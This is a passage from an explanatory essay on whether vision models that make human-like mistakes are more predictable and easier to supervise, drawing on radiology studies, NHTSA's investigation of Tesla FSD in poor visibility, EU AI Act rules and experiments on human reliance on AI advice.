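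The outcome depended on the type of abnormality. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), the team could not establish whether people and networks used different features. For soft tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that radiologists ignored, outside the regions radiologists found most suspicious. The difference appeared only when the team analysed the two types separately.

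Pooling results can hide such a difference. In a hypothetical example, blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 20 points on specks and not at all on soft tissue, while it lowers a network's accuracy by 10 points on each. On an equal mixture of the two, the radiologists and the network both lose 10 points, which would suggest that blur affects them in the same way.

The fine detail could be a real sign of cancer that radiologists have never learned to use, or a by-product of how the images were made. Filtering alone can't show which. Either way, a change in a scanner's processing might alter the network's answers while the picture looked the same to the radiologist, so human review could fail as a safeguard. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test a change of scanner.

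### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that can control the car, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now uses only cameras to perceive the road. A separate degradation detection system is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

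In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's FSD system after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an improved detector the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

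That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and named six more recent incidents to examine. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October 2026 and lists the engineering analysis, but no recall or closure in this investigation.

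The agency has so far raised concerns but has not announced a finding of a defect. It also defines a relevant crash broadly. FSD need only have been on at some point from 15 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and a consumer's allegation can count as evidence of poor visibility.

The published evidence doesn't establish that Tesla's vision model is like B and collapses when visibility falls, because several parts of the system could have failed. The network may have missed the obstacle, the detector may have missed the glare, or the alert may have come too late for the driver to react. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception failed in those crashes, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it declined gradually or suddenly, or whether an attentive person would have seen the vehicle.

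There is also no crash rate for poor visibility. NHTSA asked for the distance driven each month in each driving mode, but not for the distance driven in fog or glare. More promisingly, it asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, at different severities where Tesla has the data. Complete answers would come close to laboratory curves of performance against severity. The agency also asked how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, which bears on whether the detector was trained on enough of them.

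NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions FSD recognises and drives through, which it recognises and hands over to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all. Drivers need the same information, and Tesla's public statements may have misled them. The agency asked Tesla to justify examples including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post claiming that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

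### Alarms, handovers and extra sensors

One remedy is to detect bad conditions, but alarms for rare conditions are often false. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also goes off in 2% of the minutes with good visibility. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two in three are false. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings, and if the car brakes at every one, the false alarms become a hazard themselves. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more periods of poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off, including any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed one degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

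Even a correct warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking travels about 83 metres in that time, which may be further than anyone can see in dense fog.

The driver also has to be paying attention. Tesla checks this mainly with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses in the glare that impairs the outside cameras. According to the release notes of November 2026, monitoring now works more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles.

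A car could slow down as visibility fell, as a careful person does, instead of either driving normally or handing over control. Slowing down would give both the cameras and the driver more time. This would be graceful degradation in Marr's sense, because the car could act on a partial answer. It can slow down knowing only that something large may be ahead, before it can tell whether it is a truck or a bus.

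Other kinds of sensor give the system information that a camera loses in fog. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues for bringing radar back mainly because radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. The article makes the same claim for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but lidar helps less because fog scatters laser light too. Each of Waymo's driverless taxis has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

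If a camera misses 85% of obstacles in fog and a radar misses 20%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 17% of the time. But a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both. Musk gave a similar reason for switching off radar, writing that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Human drivers show that vision can support driving when combined with human abilities, such as noticing when one can't see, but not that a particular network has those abilities.

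In April 2025, Tesla announced a different solution for glare called "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera signals that it said eliminates the loss of performance. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. Better processing could plausibly recover detail that glare would otherwise wash out, but it can't restore light that fog or dust blocked. NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title alone isn't evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

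### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require a particular fallback. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

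This wording does not explicitly require even performance across conditions. The provider of B could declare an average accuracy of 75%, but might still have to explain separately why 15% in fog was appropriate. Article 13 helps because the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. That includes fog if the provider knows, or should have foreseen, that it could affect accuracy. Article 13 offers less protection against a weakness that nobody has thought to test for.

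These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Act instead leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

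The United States relies more on oversight after a product reaches the road. NHTSA investigates incidents and can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, so some weaknesses are discovered only through crashes. In July 2026, China published its first mandatory standard for cars at automation Levels 3 and 4, at which the system drives without constant human supervision. The standard would therefore not apply to a supervised system such as FSD. Digital Trends reports that the standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

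## Does making human-like mistakes make a model predictable and trustworthy?

A driver who knew when her car's cameras were likely to fail could take over before they did. Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like mistakes would help her do this. They argue that a model that makes such mistakes is more predictable, and that its failures are more acceptable because they mirror the limits of human sight.

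Experiments only partly support the idea that human-like mistakes make a model predictable and trustworthy. People rate advice as more predictable when its mistakes are human-like, and they follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Their ratings also don't show that they can actually foresee a model's mistakes.

### From similar mistakes to sensible reliance

Xu and colleagues state the idea briefly and did not test it on users. Spelled out, it has three steps:

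1. The model goes wrong on the images that people get wrong.
2. People can therefore tell in advance where it will go wrong.
3. They rely on it elsewhere, and check it or do without it in those places.

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) describes a related standard from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He held that a system may make mistakes a person might make, but not ones that people would find absurd.

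Human-like mistakes are not necessarily foreseeable, because a person can predict a model's answers without knowing which are wrong. Suppose a model and a person give the same answers to 100 blurred photographs, and 80 are right. She could predict all 100 of the model's answers by looking at the photographs herself, but she would also think all 100 were right. She can foresee the 20 mistakes only if she can tell when she is unsure.

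A person can often tell when her judgment is unreliable, since thick fog is easy to notice. Mild damage to an image can be more misleading. Xu and colleagues suggest that it can create a "false lead", which causes several people to choose the same wrong label. Someone misled this way may not feel unsure, and a model that makes the same mistake will seem to confirm her answer.

Existing models may also be too unlike people for the idea to work well. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of the 52 models in the 2021 study, at 0.281. If CLIP and a person had that error consistency and each got 70% of a set of images right, CLIP would miss about 50% of the images the person missed and 22% of those the person got right. The person's mistakes would help predict CLIP's, but about half of CLIP's mistakes would still be on images the person recognised.

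### Being trusted and deserving trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. On their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to some "contract", such as reading road signs correctly in daylight, and accepts a risk by relying on it. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact keep to that contract, so trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

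Under one definition, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Accurate models may tend to have attractive interfaces because well-funded companies can produce both. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would keep trusting it if its accuracy fell. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more people's trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

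Another example from Jacovi and colleagues supports the case for predictability. A classifier that chooses between two labels and is right only half the time can still be useful if a user learns that it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, because she can then rely on it for the first group. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Human-like mistakes might provide such a pattern. The resulting trust would be warranted only if it came from people recognising the pattern, and not from a general feeling that the model thinks as they do.

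### Advice with human-like and opposite errors

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested how people respond to advice with different kinds of mistakes. They began by asking 305 people to answer 50 questions in one of three tasks:

- judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21;
- predicting from a short profile whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years;
- predicting from a summary of a speed date whether one participant wanted to see the other again.

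The answers showed which questions people found hard. The team then created the advice by flipping some of the correct answers. One decision aid was wrong only on the questions that people most often got wrong, so its errors were human-like. Another was wrong only on the questions that people most often got right, and a third was wrong at random. The three were equally accurate. In one version, their accuracy matched that of a majority vote of the first group, which was right 60% to 76% of the time depending on the task. In another, they were right 84% of the time.

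Another 596 people each worked with one aid. They gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and could change their answer. For the first 25 questions, they learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right. For the other 25, they got no such feedback but won or lost ten cents on each answer. (The study's total of 901 people includes the group who only answered the questions.)

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Opposite errors |
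|---|---|---|---|
| How often the advice opposed the person's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Opposing advice that people took | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Good opposing advice that people took | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Bad opposing advice that people took | 34% | 21% | 12% |

The last two rows follow from the study's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

On five-point scales, people rated the human-like aids 0.6 points more predictable and 0.4 points more useful than the opposite-error aids. They also wrongly believed the human-like aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate. The human-like aids scored significantly higher than the random aids only on predictability. The differences in perceived usefulness and accuracy came mostly from low ratings of the opposite-error aids. Absurd mistakes may therefore reduce trust more than human-like mistakes increase it.

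Because the team varied accuracy as well as the type of error, the experiment resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose. The 84% aids were on average 17 percentage points more accurate than the others, and people accepted opposing advice from them about 18 points more often, so that part of their trust was warranted. But changing the errors from opposite to human-like, with no change in accuracy, raised acceptance by about 15 points in the same analysis, almost as much as the 17-point difference in accuracy did.

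People also took nearly three times as much bad advice from the human-like aids as from the opposite-error aids, because the opposite-error aids gave bad advice only on questions that most people found easy, where it was easy to reject. If good and bad advice had been equally common, people would have reached the right answer in about 56% of their disagreements with the human-like aids and 62% of those with the opposite-error aids. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report no evidence that similarity helps people tell good advice from bad. This counts against the last step of the proposal, in which people rely on the model only where they should.

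The opposite-error aids also changed more decisions, because they disagreed with people more often. They increased people's agreement with the advice by about 14 points, compared with 10 for the human-like aids. They also raised accuracy slightly more, though the team calls this difference borderline (p < 0.05). Human-like aids corrected occasional slips on questions that most people got right, while opposite-error aids helped with hard questions but led some people to abandon correct answers to easy ones.

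Participants only rated how well they could predict the aids, so the study doesn't show that they could predict the human-like ones better. Their first answers matched the human-like advice 74% of the time and the opposite-error advice 43% of the time, so expecting the aid to agree would have worked much better with the human-like aids, but this again predicts answers rather than mistakes. The errors were also artificially extreme, and none of the tasks tested people on systematically damaged images.

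### Do failures on easy tasks put people off?

If people dislike mistakes that no person would make, they should avoid a system that succeeds at hard tasks and fails at easy ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had good reason to expect this. They cite *Human Learning about AI*, in which Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) found that people estimate that an AI system is less accurate after it fails at an "easy" task than after it fails at a "hard" one. People project their own sense of difficulty onto the machine, so failure at a task they find easy looks like evidence of general incompetence. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people judged a model less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as easy.

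Anthis and colleagues tested whether this affects what people do. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. For each diagram, the experimenters drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the random price rather than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

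More failures led to lower bids, from an average of $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But the difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing failures on hard ones (p = 0.161).

This is decent evidence against a large effect. The team chose a sample size that would probably detect a difference of about $0.05 but could easily miss a difference of $0.01 or $0.02. Bids may also not have been very sensitive to differences between tools. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to $0.45 a try, $0.20 more than one that succeeds half the time, but the bids differed by only $0.06, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they could get such good results.

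Beliefs did shift a little, with failures on easy diagrams lowering people's general expectations of AI significantly more than failures on hard ones (p = 0.036). In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely did not, perhaps because they already expected AI to fail in odd places. If so, the appeal of human-like mistakes could fade as people get used to AI.

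To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between the alignment and the clarity of a system's pattern of failure. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user already expects, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the system can do. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it has superhuman arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what it can and can't do and rely on it without hesitation. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because the user needs fewer examples to see the pattern, but experience or an obvious pattern can produce clarity too.

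In their experiment, "fails on simple diagrams" was about as obvious a pattern as "fails on complex diagrams", which may be why people treated the two alike. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the team did not vary how obvious the pattern was, though they propose doing so next. If it is correct, it would matter a great deal for vision, because a weakness to one type of noise is much less obvious than a weakness to complex diagrams.

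### Learning where a model fails

An earlier experiment did vary how hard the pattern was to learn. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies a model's "error boundary", which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants played a game in which coloured shapes moved along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, so players could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

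Marvin's failures followed arbitrary rules, such as failing on every small circle. Players gradually learned such rules, even though people don't find small circles especially hard to judge. They did better when the rule was a single combination of two features ("red and square") than when it joined two combinations ("red and square, or small and circular"). Their scores also tended to fall as the shapes varied in more ways. Bansal and colleagues report that rules without exceptions were also easier to learn.

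A model's mistakes can be learnable without being human-like, but learning them took time and money. One player noticed that Marvin failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later slipped up on a small red one again. This player needed about 45 rounds to get most decisions right. In a car, each failure a person learns from could be a crash. Human-like mistakes would have an advantage here if people could recognise the pattern before seeing any failures.

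The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Players got feedback after every round, and the team discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless workers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports less encouraging results from another experiment, in which people overestimated AI systems relative to themselves and only partly learned the systems' strengths and weaknesses. They also expected a system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't.

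Assuming that a model that handles some conditions will handle others is dangerous when the model fails unevenly. A driver who has watched a car cope with rain and snow will tend to assume that it copes with fog. The obvious remedy is to make the model's accuracy more even across conditions, so that her assumption is closer to the truth. This wouldn't require the model to make the same mistakes as she does on individual images.

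People have some insight into how networks classify images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* describes eight experiments on images designed to fool a network. In one, 200 people looked at 48 images that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a pinwheel or a bagel. For each image, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken from another image. Across the experiments, people could anticipate the networks' answers, so mistakes that look absurd at first can make some sense to people afterwards. But picking the more likely of two labels is much easier than noticing, without any prompt, that a network is about to fail on an ordinary photograph.

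### A checker with the same blind spots

The main objection to human-like mistakes is that a person checking a model is least likely to catch the mistakes she would have made herself. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of the same 100 images right, and she checks all the model's answers. The table shows how their results might overlap.

| How their mistakes overlap | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Best possible result | Result if she sides with the right answer in 65% of disagreements |
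|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared (error consistency 1) | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Half shared (0.375) | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 83 |
| Unrelated (0) | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 85 |
| None shared (−0.25) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 86 |

If she and the model make all the same mistakes, checking achieves nothing. It may even do harm, because the model's matching answers will make her more confident in the 20 wrong ones. She could in principle correct every mistake if they shared none. On this view, low error consistency with people is good in any system that a person supervises.

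Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this benefit with noisy photographs in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). People and several convolutional networks classified 4,800 images, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two observers into one answer, and estimated how strongly their scores for each label were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

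Their formula shows why this matters. Call an observer's strength the distance by which the score for the correct label tends to exceed the scores for the wrong ones, relative to the random variation in the scores. For two equally strong observers with correlation *ρ*,

strength of the pair = strength of one × √(2 ÷ (1 + *ρ*))

At a correlation of 1, the pair is no better than either observer alone. At 0.7 it is about 8% stronger, and at 0.4 it is 20% stronger. If each observer is right 70% of the time with 16 categories to choose from, the formula implies that the pair would be right about 76% of the time at a correlation of 0.7 and 82% at 0.4.

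When one observer is stronger, the full formula implies that the weaker one stops adding anything once its strength falls to *ρ* times the other's. A person paired with a stronger network would need more than 40% of its strength to contribute at a correlation of 0.4, and more than 70% at 0.7. As models become stronger relative to people, human checkers would therefore stop being useful sooner if the models' mistakes were more human-like. Steyvers and colleagues found the reverse problem with AlexNet, which was sometimes so inaccurate that two people did better together than one person and AlexNet.

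These gains came from a formula that weighed the answers, and people don't combine advice this way. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies of assisted decisions, people improved with an AI system's help mainly because the system was more accurate than they were, so they could have done as well by always following it. The harder test is whether the assisted person does better than both the unassisted person and the system alone.

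Defenders of human-like mistakes can reply that advice is useless unless people take it. The last column of the table partly supports them. A person who chose the right side in only half of the disagreements, as she would by tossing a coin, would get a result of 80 in every row, however different the mistakes were. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people using opposite-error aids fell significantly further short of the best possible result than people using human-like ones, partly because they rejected so much good advice.

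But in that study, aids that made the opposite errors to people still raised accuracy at least as much as aids that made human-like errors. People rejected more of their good advice, but also received more of it on the questions where they needed it. Rejecting good advice therefore reduced the benefit of different mistakes without cancelling it. This suggests helping people judge when to believe an unfamiliar answer, which doesn't require making models more human.

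A human checker may miss a model's mistakes even when they are not ones a person would make. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of methods for detecting cancer that has grown along nerves, warns that an AI tool might confidently label a positive sample as negative, which gives the pathologist no reason to look again. The pathologist may be able to recognise the cancer, but only by examining the slide. To benefit from making different mistakes from the model, the checker has to judge each case independently, ideally before seeing the model's answer, as participants did in the advice experiment. Judging each case independently takes as long as doing the task without the model.

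Some shared mistakes may also be unavoidable. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* found 823 magnified skin images that every model in the study misclassified. If each image had been equally likely to be misclassified, there would almost never have been more than about three such images. The paper attributes these errors to ambiguity in the images. If a photograph doesn't contain the answer, neither a more unusual model nor a second doctor can help, and the diagnosis requires another kind of evidence, such as a biopsy.

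### With a checker and without one

Whether shared mistakes are a problem depends on whether a person checks the model's output. A radiologist who reads every scan that a model reads can correct, at most, those of the model's 20 errors that she doesn't make herself. If a model sorts images and nobody checks them, all 20 errors stand, including any that a person would have caught. Its error consistency with people then has no effect on its accuracy, and what matters is how many mistakes it makes and how much harm they do.

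Human-like mistakes could still have benefits in an unsupervised system, because people already take precautions against the failures of human sight. Cyclists wear reflective clothing at night, and road authorities light dangerous crossings, because they know drivers see badly in the dark. These precautions should also give some protection against a driverless car that has trouble in the dark, but they would do little against one that overlooks cyclists in daylight because of the pattern on their jackets.

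People may also judge human-like failures less harshly. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that observers might be more forgiving when the system misses someone who is far away, poorly lit or partly hidden. It also notes that people can often predict when an image model will go wrong, though some of its mistakes still surprise them. However, an understandable miss puts a person on the track in just as much danger as a baffling one.

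A supervised car falls between these cases, because the driver watches the road but can't check every image. She needs some warning of when the car may fail, and she also needs to see what it misses. These needs concern different things, though they seem to conflict. She can use conditions such as fog as a warning, but catching a mistake depends on whether she sees the particular object the car missed.

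Suppose the driver and the car each recognise 98% of obstacles in clear weather and 60% in fog. The fog warns her equally well that the car may miss obstacles, whether or not she would miss the same ones. In fog, both miss 40% of obstacles if their misses coincide exactly, but only 16% if their misses are unrelated. The best partner for her would have trouble in the same conditions as she does but miss different obstacles. A car whose misses were unrelated to hers would have an error consistency with her of 0 within the fog, so it would score lower on that measure than a car that missed the same obstacles as she did.

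This suggests that Xu and colleagues' proposal is more convincing for conditions than for single images. Their OOD score is useful because it identifies the conditions that people find hard. A model whose accuracy fell in the same conditions as people's would be easier to supervise, even if it made quite different mistakes within each condition.

### More direct ways to foresee failure

Error consistency is at best an indirect sign that people will be able to foresee a model's failures. It is a single number averaged over many images, so a driver can't use it to judge whether to expect trouble on a given night. There are several more direct ways to give drivers that information.

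One guide to whether a model's answer is right is the model's own confidence, which has the advantage of applying to each image separately. Jacovi and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities as a way to show users which answers are likely to be right. Even a crude measure of confidence can be useful. In Steyvers and colleagues' results, a pair of people did better than one person because, when the two disagreed, the statistical model could give more weight to the more confident one. But confidence often becomes unreliable on unfamiliar corruptions, which is when people need it most.

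Another approach is to test the model under each condition and tell users the results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. "This system misses most obstacles in fog" is easy to remember and doesn't require a driver to understand how networks process images. It would also correct her tendency to assume that a system that works well in rain works well in fog. But such descriptions cover only the conditions someone thought to test, and a long list of weaknesses would be hard to remember. Human-like failure would have an advantage in the untested conditions if the resemblance held there too. Xu and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since models that were relatively human-like under mild damage were often much less so under severe damage.

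The most direct way to test predictability is to ask people to predict a model's failures and count how often they are right. Researchers who study explanations of AI already do something similar when they measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict what a model will do with a given input. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this measure for evaluating whether users can anticipate a model's behaviour.

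None of the studies described here asked people to predict when a model would fail on damaged photographs. Xu and colleagues compared mistakes but had no users. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked users how predictable the advice was but did not ask them to predict it. Participants in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* predicted the labels a network gave to images made to fool it, not whether it would be right about an ordinary picture in noise or fog. The players in Bansal and colleagues' study learned to predict failures, but the task used coloured shapes and invented rules.

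The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would choose models with similar accuracy under each corruption but different error consistency with people. Participants would see a damaged photograph and bet on whether a particular model would recognise it, before seeing its answer. Some would have no experience of the model, some would have seen 50 of its results, and others would be given its confidence or a table of its accuracy under each corruption. If the bets were more accurate for the more human-like models, the proposal would have its first direct support. If the table improved the bets more than human-like errors did, it would make sense to publish such tables.

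Counting correct predictions can overstate how well people foresee a model's failures. If a model is right about 80% of the images, someone who always predicts success will be correct 80% of the time without foreseeing a single failure. A better score would be how often people predict failure on images the model gets wrong, minus how often they predict it on images the model gets right. Someone who always predicts success would score 0.

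Public data from another task could help answer a similar question. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues guessed whether the tool would succeed in each of the ten demonstrations, and earned ten cents for each correct guess. The team analyzed the later bids, but anyone could use the data to check whether people learned to predict failures sooner when the tool failed on complex diagrams, as a person would, than when it failed on simple ones.
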